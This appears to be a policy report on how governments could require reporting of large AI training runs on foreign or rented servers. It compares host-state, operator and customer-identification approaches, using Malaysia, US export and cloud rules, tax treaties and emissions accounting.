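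Within a week, CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* reported that Malaysia was investigating Megaspeed after all. The company denies the allegations. Johari had asked Nvidia to be more open about its transactions, and said that any re-export case would need names and shipping manifests. Although the building, the tenant and the servers were all in Malaysia, much of the scrutiny came from abroad, and Malaysia wanted the supplier's help to establish the facts. This is only one case, and it concerns where chips went rather than what anyone trained on them, but a host state would face the same shortage of information in a training case.

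Inspections also take trained people, and Malaysia's data centre industry is growing quickly. Malaysia has approved 117 projects, of which 55 are running. The Straits Times' *Strict environmental conditions imposed on data centres, says Malaysian PM Anwar* reports that all 117 would need up to 23,500 MW once complete, about ten times what the country's data centres had contracted for by August. Existing oversight is limited. Malaysiakini, in *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026), quotes the digital minister as saying that data centres currently don't have to notify the authorities even of flood damage.

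A host's leverage depends partly on what it needs from others. Malaysia relies on American chips for much of its AI infrastructure. In November 2026, the United States began requiring licences for large-scale computing services to Chinese-headquartered companies. Johari told operators in Malaysia to comply while his ministry was still asking Washington what the rule meant. A small host could struggle to insist on its own rules if they conflicted with those of its chip supplier.

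It may also not want to try. CNA puts investment in Malaysian data centres since 2021 at nearly US$100 billion. Pinsent Masons' *What the numbers tell us about Malaysia's data centre boom* (2026) reports that services grew by 5.9% in the second quarter of 2026, partly because of demand for data centres. A government that gains this much from foreign tenants has a reason not to ask them awkward questions, especially if a neighbouring country offers land and power with no questions asked. The developer in the example could respond to strict rules in B by moving its whole run to C.

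Malaysia's conduct only partly fits this account. The prime minister said in Bernama's *Non-AI Data Centres Restricted, Power and Water Supply Sufficient* (2026) that for nearly two years the country has restricted new data centres unrelated to AI while making approval easier for AI projects. That favours the sites that could host large training runs. Yet Malaysia has also tightened approvals and proposed the disclosure law. It has reason to be stricter, because its limited power and water mean it has less to lose by turning some projects away, and because it could lose access to American chips if its controls are lax.

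Tan expects the new rules to bring more scrutiny and perhaps delay some projects, but not to change demand for capacity. If he is right, a host state can ask for considerably more information before tenants leave. But his forecast concerns a disclosure law that has not been put before Parliament, and a ban on certain kinds of training might drive away more business than a disclosure requirement would.

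Scher and Thiergart describe some measures that rely less on the host's ability to interpret what it sees. One is to let small groups of chips communicate quickly with each other but limit the data that can pass between groups. The chips could still run models that answer users' questions but could not efficiently take part in a large training run. The host would need access to the hardware but not to the customer's code. Such limits suit a site covered by a promise not to train large models, but they would not help measure a run that the host permits.

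### Hosts that accept another state's law

A host state can also agree to give up some of its powers. In June 2017, Estonia and Luxembourg signed an agreement under which Estonia keeps copies of important government data and systems in a data centre in Luxembourg, an arrangement known as a data embassy. The site remains part of Luxembourg's territory, but the agreement changes which state can enforce its law there. Luxembourg's authorities may not enter or search the Estonian premises without Estonia's permission.

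Estonia's data embassy protects a government's own records. Saudi Arabia's communications regulator proposed something much broader in April 2025, when it published a draft Global AI Hub Law for consultation. The draft describes three types of hub:

- In a private hub, a foreign government has a data centre for its exclusive use, under its own law and with immunities that it agrees with Saudi Arabia.
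- In an extended hub, a company runs the data centre and serves customers under the foreign government's law, again on the basis of an agreement between the two states.
- In a virtual hub, a service provider hosts customers' content under the law of a designated foreign state, and Saudi authorities help to carry out orders from that state's courts.

The World Economic Forum has also put forward a framework for "digital embassies".

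Suppose B adopted a similar law and the operator's site there became an extended hub for A. A could then apply its reporting rules to servers in B with B's consent, and B would have promised not to apply some of its own. Which rules each state could apply would depend on the terms. An agreement about the confidentiality of customer data might not cover the reporting of training compute. B might also reserve the right to inspect the site for safety or national security.

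Such an agreement could help or hurt enforcement. If B gives up its right of entry and A never sends anyone to look, the agreement removes the host's main advantage. But A is the developer's home state and may know far more about the training run than B does. If the agreement admits A's inspectors, or obliges B to carry out A's orders, A can use B's physical control of the servers to act on what it knows.

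### Servers in orbit

A server on a satellite has no host state in the ordinary sense, because Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming outer space as territory. Under Article VIII, the state that has a space object on its registry keeps jurisdiction and control over it while it is in space. Similarly, ships on the high seas are generally subject to the law of the state whose flag they fly.

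Under the Registration Convention of 1975, only a launching state can register a space object. A state qualifies if it launches the object or procures the launch, or if the launch takes place from its territory or facilities. If several states qualify, they decide together which of them registers the object and may make separate agreements about jurisdiction.

If the operator in the worked example moved its 40,000 chips to satellites, B and C would lose their territorial claims over the servers. If the operator launched the satellites from country F, F would be a launching state. D might also be one if it procured the launch, and the two would then have to agree on which of them registers the satellites. A later sale to a company from another country would not by itself move the satellites to that country's registry.

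The state of registry would have a clear right to make rules for the servers, but would find them harder to enforce than a state hosting servers on the ground. It could count the chips before launch and attach conditions to the launch licence. After launch, its inspectors could not visit, and there would be no grid connection to cut. It would have to order the operator to shut the servers down remotely, or ask the states with the ground stations to block communication with the servers.

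## The operator test: deciding who controls a server

The operator test avoids the problem that host states face when a run is split between two countries. In the worked example, the company from D operates the servers in both B and C, so it could cover the whole run in a single report.

The example assumes that one company is plainly the operator, but control of a server consists of several rights and abilities that different companies may hold. One company may own a server that it cannot log in to and that another company runs remotely for months. A law that places duties on whoever "controls and operates" the servers has to specify which rights and abilities count.

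### What control consists of

Six facts could decide the matter:

- title, or ownership of the chips
- physical custody, the ability to decide who can reach the machines
- administrator access, the highest level of login, which lets its holder install software, create accounts and read logs
- the power to schedule work, by deciding which jobs run on which chips and when
- the power to shut work off, by cutting the electricity, disconnecting the network or suspending an account
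- a contractual right to exclusive use, under which nobody else may run work on the chips during the rental

Title and exclusive use are legal rights, which a regulator can look up in an invoice or a contract. The other four are practical abilities. A contract can forbid someone to use such an ability without taking it away, so a landlord who promises never to cut the power can still cut it.

Colocation, bare-metal rental and managed cloud divide these rights and abilities differently. Any of them can also involve remote administration, in which the company responsible for the servers hires a firm in another country to run them over the network. The last column below shows the case where a data centre's owner hires such a firm.

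| | Colocation | Bare-metal rental | Managed cloud | Remote administration from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title to the chips | Customer or its leasing company | Operator or its leasing company | Operator or its leasing company | Local owner or its leasing company |
| Physical custody | Landlord, though the customer may lock its own racks | Operator or its landlord | Operator or its landlord | Staff at the site |
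| Administrator access | Customer | Customer for the operating system, operator for the hardware controls | Operator for the physical machines, customer within its account | Foreign administrator |
| Scheduling | Customer | Customer | Operator assigns machines, customer submits jobs | Foreign administrator, on the owner's instructions |
| Shut-off | Customer or landlord | Customer or operator | Customer or operator | Foreign administrator by command, site staff by hand |
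| Exclusive use | Customer | Customer | Customer, if the contract reserves machines | Whoever has rented the machines |

In bare-metal rental, the customer and the operator share even administrator access, because a server usually has a small separate processor through which the operator can restart or wipe it without the customer's password.

The power to shut off work on a server does not by itself identify the operator, because landlords and electricity companies have it too. Heim and colleagues say compute providers can enforce rules by restricting access for customers who break them. To do this, a provider must be able to single out one customer's work. A landlord can cut off a tenant, but not one of the tenant's customers.

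Suppose the operator in the worked example owns the chips and rents them out as bare metal. Title and custody then point to the operator from D, while scheduling and access to the operating system point to the developer from A. The right to exclusive use formally belongs first to the reseller from E, which passes it on. If the operator also hires a firm in country F to administer the hardware, a rule based on administrative access would point to F, where none of the servers are located and none of the other companies are based.

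### The five roles in American chip controls

American export regulators faced this division of roles in their validated-end-user programme, which lets vetted companies receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department, split the data-centre version of the programme in two. "Universal" status lets companies from the United States and certain allied countries build data centres in most of the world under one authorisation (Mondaq, 2025). "National" status is open to companies from more countries, but covers only specified locations up to a specified scale.

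According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), different companies may do each of the following:

- own the data centre
- provide its physical security
- own the advanced computing hardware
- provide its logical security
- have access to the computing capacity

Logical security is protection through software, such as passwords, encryption and network rules. It usually goes with administrator access. Access to the computing capacity is the role of a customer that runs its own jobs. The list has no separate role for shutting off work, though several of these companies could do it.

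BIS chose the owner of the chips as the applicant. If the owner cannot certify everything itself, it must name the other companies involved in running the data centre, and BIS may require it to obtain written assurances from them. Under the regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a cloud provider must describe its process for managing its tenants' identities and access, but this description does not have to list the tenants.

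Ownership suits export licensing because the chips cross the border and an invoice shows who bought them. It suits a reporting duty less well, because a leasing company that owned the 40,000 H100s in the example would have to ask other companies for almost every fact about the run. BIS also uses a standard closer to control for validated end users generally, who may use the goods they receive at their own facility or at one over which they demonstrate "effective control".

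The programme's future is uncertain. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind and replace the wider rule that had introduced the split, according to Pillsbury. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that in March 2026 BIS withdrew a draft final rule, apparently meant to rescind parts of the earlier one. The data-centre guidelines were still in the regulations in August, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*.

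### Data in a company's possession, custody or control

American law on access to stored data makes companies responsible for data they can retrieve, even from servers in another country. The law took this form after a dispute over whether responsibility should depend on where the data is stored or who controls it.

In December 2013, a federal magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft email account in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to retrieve the emails, which it stored in Dublin. The government argued that the disclosure would take place in the United States because Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from there. Microsoft argued that the Stored Communications Act of 1986, under which the judge had issued the warrant, did not apply to data stored abroad.

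The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit sided with Microsoft in 2016. It found that the statute focused on protecting users' privacy, and held that the invasion of privacy would occur in Ireland, where Microsoft would have to seize the emails. The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018. A month later Congress changed the law by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, and the Court dismissed the case because there was nothing left to decide.

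The Act requires a provider to preserve or disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Any one of the three is enough, so two companies can be responsible for the same file. The Act does not define these words, which also appear in the rules on exchanging evidence in American civil cases. In those cases, some courts require a legal right to obtain a document, while others accept a practical ability to get it. Under the practical-ability test, an American parent company is more likely to have control of data held by a foreign subsidiary.

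Richardson and colleagues note that China, too, has laws that compel its companies to hand over data regardless of where they store it. The CLOUD Act gives providers a specific way to challenge an order for data whose disclosure the host state's law forbids, but only if that state has an agreement with the United States under the Act. Otherwise, a provider has to rely on the general principles by which American courts weigh conflicts with foreign law.

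Suppose D in the example is the United States. With a valid order, the American authorities could require the operator to hand over its contract with the reseller, its billing records and any saved copy of the model on its disks in B. The developer's exclusive use of the cluster would not exempt the operator, because the operator would still have the data. If the developer had encrypted the model and kept the key, the operator might have only an unreadable copy to hand over, and the Act does not require the operator to be able to decrypt it.

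The Act applies to providers of communication services and "remote computing services", which the older statute defines as storage or processing offered to the public. This definition probably covers a company that rents out chips commercially, but not a technology group that trains models only on its own machines or a landlord that supplies only space and power.

The standard is well suited to an investigation because it covers every provider that can produce the evidence. But it applies to existing data. It does not require anyone to calculate a run's training compute or report it in advance, and it does not determine who has to stop the computation.

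### Servers at a company's disposal in tax law

Tax treaties determine when a server gives a foreign company a taxable presence in a country. Most treaties let a country tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a "permanent establishment" there, meaning a fixed place through which it carries on business. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes a model treaty and a commentary that governments use to interpret their own treaties.

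In December 2000, the OECD published its conclusions on how the definition applied to online business, as Inland Revenue's *Location of web and server sites has few tax implications* (2001) reported for New Zealand companies. Under the resulting passages in the OECD's *Commentary on Article 5 Concerning the Definition of Permanent Establishment*, a website cannot be a place of business because it consists of software and data, but the server that stores it has a physical location and can be a place of business for the company that has the server at its disposal.

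A company that owns or leases a server and also operates it has the server at its disposal. One that pays an internet provider to host its website usually does not, even if it chose the server and its location. The OECD's *Revised Draft on the Application of the Permanent Establishment Definition* (2000) explains that hosting contracts typically gave the website's owner control over the website's software, but no control over the server and no right to particular space. One commentator had objected that customers who paid by disk space had that space at their disposal. The working party replied that how the price was calculated did not turn hosting into the rental of a disk or a server.

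Unlike the owner of a hosted website, a developer that rents a whole cluster as bare metal has a right to particular machines, runs their operating systems and can exclude other users. It therefore has a much stronger claim to have the servers at its disposal. A customer that sends jobs to a managed cloud without knowing which machines will run them is closer to the website owner.

Other passages of the commentary support this distinction. When a mobile phone company's customers roam abroad, the company does not have the foreign network at its disposal, because it neither operates that network nor has physical access to it. Similarly, a company does not carry on business through a supplier's premises merely because it benefits from the supplier's services.

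The commentary has a separate rule for leased equipment whose supplier also provides staff. If the staff only operate and maintain the equipment under the customer's direction, responsibility and control, the supplier is still just leasing it. If they help decide what work the equipment does, or maintain it under the supplier's control, the supplier may itself be running a business there. For rented chips, the equivalent evidence would be who instructs the technicians and who can overrule whom on how a machine is used.

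A company does not need a legal right to use a place to have a permanent establishment there, so premises it occupies illegally can qualify. A company whose drivers use a customer's loading dock every day does not have a permanent establishment at the dock, because their presence is too limited. *Unpacking Home Office Permanent Establishment Guidance* (2026) lists three considerations from the commentary: the company's effective power to use the location, the extent of its presence there and the activities it performs.

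A server makes a company taxable only if the company has it at its disposal, the server stays in one place for long enough, and the company uses it for more than preparatory or auxiliary work such as advertising. Training a model would probably meet the last condition, since it is central to an AI developer's business.

The condition about time is harder to meet. According to the OECD, countries have not normally found a permanent establishment where a company kept a place of business for less than six months, although there are exceptions for recurring use. The developer in the example rents the chips for 120 days, so it would probably have no taxable presence in B or C. If it rented them for a year, it might have one in both. A reporting law should not copy this condition, because the run crosses 10^26 operations on its 74th day.

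Tax authorities also had to decide whether a server could count as a place of business if nobody from the company was present. In the draft of March 2000, some countries wanted to require people in the country where the equipment stood, while others thought automated equipment could be enough. The final commentary does not require staff at the site if the equipment does not need them. A server can therefore be its operator's place of business even if the operator runs it from abroad.

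Governments disagree about the server rule. HMRC's *Non-residents trading in the UK* states that a server cannot by itself be a permanent establishment for a company that sells online, whether the company owns it, rents it or otherwise has it at its disposal. Chile and Greece do not accept all of the commentary's interpretations of servers, and Portugal has reserved the right not to follow them. Germany has left open whether buying capacity on another company's pipeline or cable can put the pipeline or cable itself at the buyer's disposal, a question much closer to rented compute.

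Under the tax rule, exclusive use can matter a great deal when the customer also runs the machines. But the rule is meant to divide taxing rights between countries, and it excludes brief or minor activity by design. A regulator looking for large training runs has less reason to exclude such activity.

### Operational and financial control in emissions accounts

Emissions accounting has a similar problem, because one company may own a site that another runs. Many companies report their emissions using the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's corporate standard, published by the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development. Under the revised 2004 edition, a company can count either a share of each operation's emissions in proportion to its ownership, or all the emissions from the operations it controls. If it chooses control, it must also choose between two definitions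 of control.

A company has operational control if it has full authority to introduce and implement its operating policies at the site. It can have this control even though its partners may have to approve some decisions, such as a large investment. A company has financial control if it can direct the operation's financial and operating policies to benefit economically from it. A company with financial control usually also has most of the risks and rewards of ownership.

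The distinction affects how a company classifies emissions from electricity. The standard classes emissions from electricity that a company buys for its own operations as scope 2, which it has to report. Emissions elsewhere in its supply chain, including some from leased equipment, are scope 3, which is optional to report under this edition.

At rated power, the GPUs in the example would use about 80 GWh over the 120 days. Suppose the developer's contract counts as an operating lease, under which most of the risks and rewards of ownership stay with the operator. If the developer sets its reporting boundary by financial control, it puts the emissions from the 80 GWh in scope 3. If it uses operational control, the standard normally treats it as running the equipment, and the emissions belong in scope 2. A customer that believes it lacks operational control can still use scope 3, but must explain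 why in its report.

Suppose the operator can also choose its definition of control. If it uses operational control and regards the developer as running the chips, while the developer uses financial control, neither includes the 80 GWh in scope 2. If they swap definitions, both include it. The electricity can therefore be left out or counted twice even when both companies follow the standard correctly. A law on training compute could avoid this by prescribing one definition for everyone.

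Even with a single definition, exclusive use may not settle who has operational control. The developer decides what the chips compute and how intensively to use them. The operator sets the maintenance schedule, the safety rules and usually the cooling. Both have operating policies for the same machines, and it is doubtful whether either has *full* authority. A reporting law would have to specify which policies matter. For training compute, policies on how customers use the chips are more relevant than policies on cooling.

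### When contracts divide control

The main objection to the operator test is that companies can divide control by contract until nobody appears to hold it. Suppose a leasing company owns the 40,000 chips and landlords in B and C own the buildings. The reseller in E has the exclusive right to use the servers but no password. A firm in F administers them, but its contract allows it to act only on the reseller's instructions. The developer in A launches the jobs under a contract that describes the arrangement as a purchase of computing services.

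Each company could deny that it "controls and operates" the servers. The leasing company and the landlords do not run them, and the administrator only follows instructions. The reseller cannot log in, and the developer claims to be just a customer. If a company must have most of the six elements of control to count as the operator, there may be no operator.

Such a structure can have legitimate business purposes, since leasing spreads the cost of the chips and specialist administrators may do the work better. But a company that wanted to avoid a duty could create the same division within its own group by giving the chips, staff and customer contracts to different subsidiaries. A reporting law that tested each company in a group separately, as the OECD commentary does, would therefore be easy to avoid.

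Contracts can divide these abilities but not eliminate them. Someone must have the administrator passwords to keep the servers running, and someone must decide which job to launch. Legislators can also override a contract that forbids an administrator to report or a landlord to cut the power. But there may be no single company that knows enough about the run, can stop it and is within the regulator's reach. There are three main ways to deal with this.

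The law can presume that a particular company is the operator unless it proves otherwise. New Zealand has reserved the right to use a similar rule in its tax treaties, treating a company as having a permanent establishment if it uses or leases substantial equipment for more than six months. For training compute, legislators could presume that the owner of the chips is the operator, because owners are relatively easy to find. A leasing company could then pass the duty on by naming the firm that runs the servers. To prevent owners from naming a shell company, the law could require the named firm to accept the duty and have staff or assets where the regulator can enforce that duty.

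A presumption saves the regulator from working out from the contracts who controls the servers. It may still be unfair to a company that has little say over them but cannot persuade another company to accept the duty, because it would have to obtain the information from others or risk a penalty.

Alternatively, the law could make every company with administrator access, custody or a right to exclusive use jointly responsible for ensuring that the regulator receives a report, and accept one report on behalf of all. No company could then avoid the duty by claiming that another was responsible. The drawbacks are duplicate reports, disputes over confidential information and the risk that each company assumes another has filed. BIS's validated-end-user programme reduces these problems by making one company the applicant and having it name the others and obtain their assurances where necessary.

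The third option is a list of facts that a regulator or court weighs in each case. It handles unusual contracts best, because relabelling an agreement does not change who has the passwords. It is also the least predictable option. The OECD published two drafts of its guidance on servers before the final version, and several governments still reject parts of it. A developer needs to know who must report a 120-day training run before starting it, so this uncertainty is a problem.

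The law can combine these approaches by presuming at the start which company has to report, using joint duties to cover what that company does not know, and settling disputes with a list of facts. It can also assign duties according to what each party is able to do. An order to stop the run could go to anyone able to stop it without cutting off unrelated customers, while the duty to record chips and hours of use could go to whoever administers the hardware.

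In the divided version of the example, the firm in F would keep the records, the reseller would identify its customer, and the landlords would cut the power only as a last resort. D, the operator's home state, would no longer have an obvious company to regulate, because its firm's role is now split among several firms in other countries. To get the records, a government would need authority over the firm in F, or help from a state with that authority.

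## What cloud operators can know and report about their customers' training

Even a company that is clearly the operator may be unable to answer a regulator's questions, because operators have detailed records of their machines but often know much less about the people using them.

### Operators as intermediaries

Governments rely heavily on developers to report their own training runs, and Heim and colleagues doubt that developers will always do so accurately. They would therefore give operators duties like those of banks under money-laundering rules. A bank identifies its customers, keeps records, asks about suspicious payments and can refuse to make them. Heim and colleagues give operators four functions:

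- As securers, operators protect their buildings, hardware and networks so that outsiders cannot steal a model or disrupt its training.
- As record keepers, they store information about who their customers are and how much computing capacity each one uses.
- As verifiers, they check customers' identities and claims, such as a claim to be training several small models rather than one large one.
- As enforcers, they limit or withdraw capacity when a customer breaks the rules.

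Reporting is a separate duty from keeping records. In many cases, operators would keep records and hand them over only in response to a legal demand or when they found a violation. For a very large training run, a regulator could require operators to report without waiting for a request.

Enforcement is technically the easiest function, because operators already suspend accounts. An operator could also refuse to provide a large cluster until the customer proves that it has notified the government. Blocking one particular model would be much harder, since the operator would have to inspect the customer's code or data.

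The scheme is weakest when the operator and the developer belong to the same group or are close partners, because both gain from hiding a training run. For these cases, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes and direct inspections. They also raise the possibility of licensing operators.

### What the operator's records show

Operators collect most of the relevant information already, to bill customers and keep the machines running. Heim and colleagues compiled the following picture from privacy policies and conversations with companies:

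| Information | What it can show | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, IP addresses | Who pays and where users log in from | Yes, with false details |
| Hardware ordered and hours used | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Whether the machines are busy and working together | Yes, but training would probably slow down |
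| Activity of each chip's cores and memory | Roughly how much arithmetic the chips did | Yes, but training would probably slow down |
| Code, data and training settings | What the customer is training | Operators normally cannot see these |

Only some operators collect readings from individual chips. In bare-metal rental, the operator may need the customer's cooperation to get them, but it still controls the network and can measure power use.

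A cloud operator can calculate an upper limit on a customer's training compute from billing records. In the worked example, 40,000 H100s running at peak speed for 120 days could perform about 4.1 × 10^26 operations, but utilisation is 40%, so the actual total is about 1.6 × 10^26. To calculate the actual total, the operator has to estimate utilisation or measure it, for instance with the counters built into each chip. Power consumption is a rougher guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

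The operator must then determine what the computation was for. Large training runs have some recognisable features. They keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, the machines exchange data in regular patterns, and little data passes between the cluster and the internet. A cluster used to answer users' questions has much more outside traffic.

Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that reached 95% accuracy on data from over 3,000 workloads run on AI chips. This figure needs careful interpretation because the task was to tell ten model designs apart, not to identify frontier training runs. The researchers also generated most of the test workloads themselves, on far fewer kinds of hardware than a commercial operator has.

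A 5% error rate could also cause many false alarms. If an operator checks 1,000 workloads and ten are reportable training runs, a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time in either direction would flag nine or ten of those runs and about 50 other workloads. Heim and colleagues would reduce this problem by checking only customers with enough hardware for frontier training, asking them to declare their workloads, and investigating when the measurements don't match the declaration.

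The patterns also change as developers adopt new methods. Reinforcement learning, for example, can require a model to generate huge numbers of answers during training, so the training may look like serving users. A developer could disguise training as another kind of workload, though the lost efficiency would be expensive on a run that costs tens of millions of dollars.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a more recent paper on international agreements, mentions classification as an automated check alongside rerunning workloads that developers have declared. Koopmanschap and Barten also include inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic among the controls they consider sufficient for a monitored site. Only two of the eight proposed agreements they compare include KYC checks by compute providers.

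### What the records cannot settle

Even a perfect classifier would not reveal a model's purpose, because the same hardware readings could come from training a general chatbot or a model that finds security flaws. The readings also do not identify the model, so an operator could not tell whether a customer was training a new model or continuing to train one brought from elsewhere.

Heim and colleagues see confidential computing as a possible solution. It uses a protected area of a chip to keep code and data hidden from the operator. The customer could use it to prove one fact about the workload, such as whether it included a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. Developers and operators have not yet fully tested this in commercial use.

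An operator also cannot see work on other companies' machines. It would notice a run split between its own sites in B and C, because it could measure the traffic between them. But if the developer rented computing power for each half from a different operator, each operator would see only its own half, which is below 10^26 operations.

Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a training run among operators to stay below the threshold is difficult in practice. A next-generation model typically needs about ten times as much training compute as its predecessor. If the threshold is just above the compute used for existing models, a developer would need more than ten operators to keep each one's share below it, and few companies can supply that much capacity. This argument does not apply to the worked example, which uses only 1.6 times the threshold and therefore needs just two operators.

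The developer could also use two operators in turn, spending 60 days with each. Each would again see about half the total compute, but at the full speed of 1.58 × 10^19 operations per second. This is why Heim and colleagues want operators to record speed as well as total compute. To connect the two halves, the operators would still have to share information about their shared customer, which could raise antitrust problems.

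### Three duties under Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 placed separate reporting duties on developers, holders of large clusters and IaaS providers with foreign customers. The Commerce Department proposed two rules to carry them out:

| | Developers | Holders of large clusters | IaaS providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A training run above 10^26 operations | A cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, with fast networking | A foreign person training a large model that could help with cyberattacks |
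| What the report covers | Training plans, security, ownership of the weights, safety tests | The cluster's existence, location and computing power | The foreign person's identity and the existence of the run |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | Defense Production Act | International Emergency Economic Powers Act |
| Proposed rule | September 2024 | September 2024 | January 2024 |

The two laws behind the order explain much of this division. The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information to assess American industry's ability to support national defence. The emergency powers law lets it control transactions with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The order therefore did not require cloud companies to report American customers' training. American developers would report their own training, and there would be no operator's report to check theirs against.

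### The January 2024 proposal on foreign customers

The customer-identification rule began with Executive Order 13984, which President Trump issued in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers and quickly replacing them after an attack. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined that order's identity checks with the AI reporting duty from Executive Order 14110.

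The proposal would require American providers to collect every prospective customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and to verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is an individual who has substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. The proposal covers managed services and bare-metal rental.

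Providers would also have to report any transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity (wording quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *Proposed Rulemaking by US Department of Commerce Introduces New Obligations*). They would have to report within 15 calendar days of the transaction, or of learning about it, according to Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024). A provider would be treated as knowing about such training if it was aware of a high probability that the training would take place, and it would still have to report if it had deliberately avoided the facts.

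Classification matters much less because the proposal says "could". The proposal left the technical definition of a large model for later, but suppose it had set a threshold of 10^26 operations. If D in the example is the United States and the developer is foreign, the operator can see from an order for 40,000 chips over 120 days that the customer could pass that threshold, and could report this without measuring anything. But a foreign company renting the same cluster to serve users might also trigger a report.

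The rule would apply to any "United States person" that offers IaaS, including American resellers. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to exclude foreign subsidiaries after some commenters argued that covering them would exceed the order's authority. If the American operator in the example sold its capacity in B through a company incorporated there, that company would not be a US provider under the rule. The rule would also not cover an operator from any other country, as JD Supra notes.

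### The September 2024 proposal on developers and clusters

The September proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), would require reports from "covered U.S. persons". This term includes:

- US citizens and lawful permanent residents, wherever they are
- companies and other organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches
- any individual located in the United States

The definition covers companies by nationality and individuals by nationality or location. An American developer would have to report a run on servers in B and C. Renting servers in the United States would not make a foreign developer a covered person, but an engineer who ran the training from California might be covered as an individual.

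Each quarter, a covered person would notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. A multiply-and-add step, the basic calculation in training, counts as two operations. After being notified, BIS would send detailed questions, which the covered person would have 30 days to answer. For seven quarters after its last reportable activity, it would have to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new to report.

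If the run in the example started on 1 January 2027, an American developer that had planned it by 15 July 2026 would have to include it in the notice due that day, about five and a half months before training began. The EU's energy reporting would not produce a figure until more than a year after training ended.

The cluster threshold is much harder to reach. Executive Order 14110 initially set it at 10^20 operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second, and BIS proposed raising the networking figure to 300. At the example's peak speed, reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s. The 40,000 chips together reach only about 4 × 10^19, so the operator would have no cluster to report even though the run exceeds the training threshold. A cluster just below the limit could perform 10^26 operations in about 29 days at 40% utilisation.

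The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presented the proposed rule as covering the leading cloud providers, but a provider would report as the holder of a cluster. The customer, not the provider, would have to report a training run the customer carried out on that cluster, and only if the customer was itself a covered person.

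### What remains of the scheme

Neither proposal had become a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the September 2024 proposal as unfinished in November 2024. The revocation removed the order that this proposal was meant to carry out, but the Defense Production Act still exists and a later government could use it again.

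The January 2024 proposal retained part of its legal basis. Its identity checks rest on Executive Order 13984, which the Trump administration (2025) still listed in March 2025 among the steps taken to address the national emergency over cyberattacks. The duty to report AI training, however, came from the revoked order. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* listed the proposal as not enacted in March 2025, and in June 2026 CNAS still found no binding duty on American cloud companies to verify their customers. The American rule of November 2026 has since introduced separate KYC duties.

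California's bill SB 1047 would have imposed duties on companies that run large computing clusters, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The state laws on frontier models now in force focus on developers.

### Where a report loses the customer's identity

The January 2024 proposal is the most detailed American attempt to get a report through a reseller. Suppose again that D is the United States and that only the operator is American. The developer from A signs a contract with the reseller from E, which has an account with the operator, and a leasing company owns the chips.

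Under the proposal, the reseller would verify the developer's identity and report the training to the operator, which would pass the report to the Commerce Department. An American provider would have to stop supplying a foreign reseller that refused to report. According to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*, the provider would also have to certify its own and its resellers' identity checks every year and would be responsible for the resellers' compliance.

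The report could be accurate without naming the company that decided to train the model, because the developer's group can sign up with the reseller through a subsidiary created for the purpose. The beneficial-owner check is meant to identify individuals, so if nobody holds 25% of a listed parent company, the reseller may record only a senior manager's name.

A second reseller makes this worse. The proposal describes a foreign reseller as someone with an account at an American provider. If the reseller from E sells to another reseller, that second reseller has no such account, and it is unclear how far the American operator would have to check on it.

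When a developer rents servers through a reseller, the operator may not know which machines the developer used. The reseller knows the developer's name but does not run the servers. The operator can measure the servers' activity but sees it under the reseller's account, together with the work of the reseller's other customers. To calculate the developer's training compute, the operator needs to know which machines the reseller assigned to each customer, and when. A report that contains only the developer's name and a statement that training took place does not include these assignments.

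The leasing company could add little beyond the operator's name. A regulator starting from the chips may not even be able to identify their owner. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. Epoch AI attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

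One remedy would be to make every reseller in the chain pass on the same customer identifier. The operator could attach its usage records to the identifier, and the regulator could match the identifier to a verified name. The operator would not need to learn the customer's identity, which might make resellers more willing to cooperate. But if the customer gave a false name at the start, the regulator would receive that false name.

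### Objections and replies

The January 2024 proposal is open to a serious privacy objection because it would cover all foreign IaaS customers, including people who rent a single small server. Collecting their details could conflict with European data protection law. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions. European courts might not accept that argument. They have already struck down two arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States.

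Heim and colleagues would avoid much of this by checking only the few companies that rent enough capacity for frontier training. Data protection law mainly protects individuals, so it limits the collection of company records much less. This approach suits a rule on training compute, but not one also meant to catch hackers.

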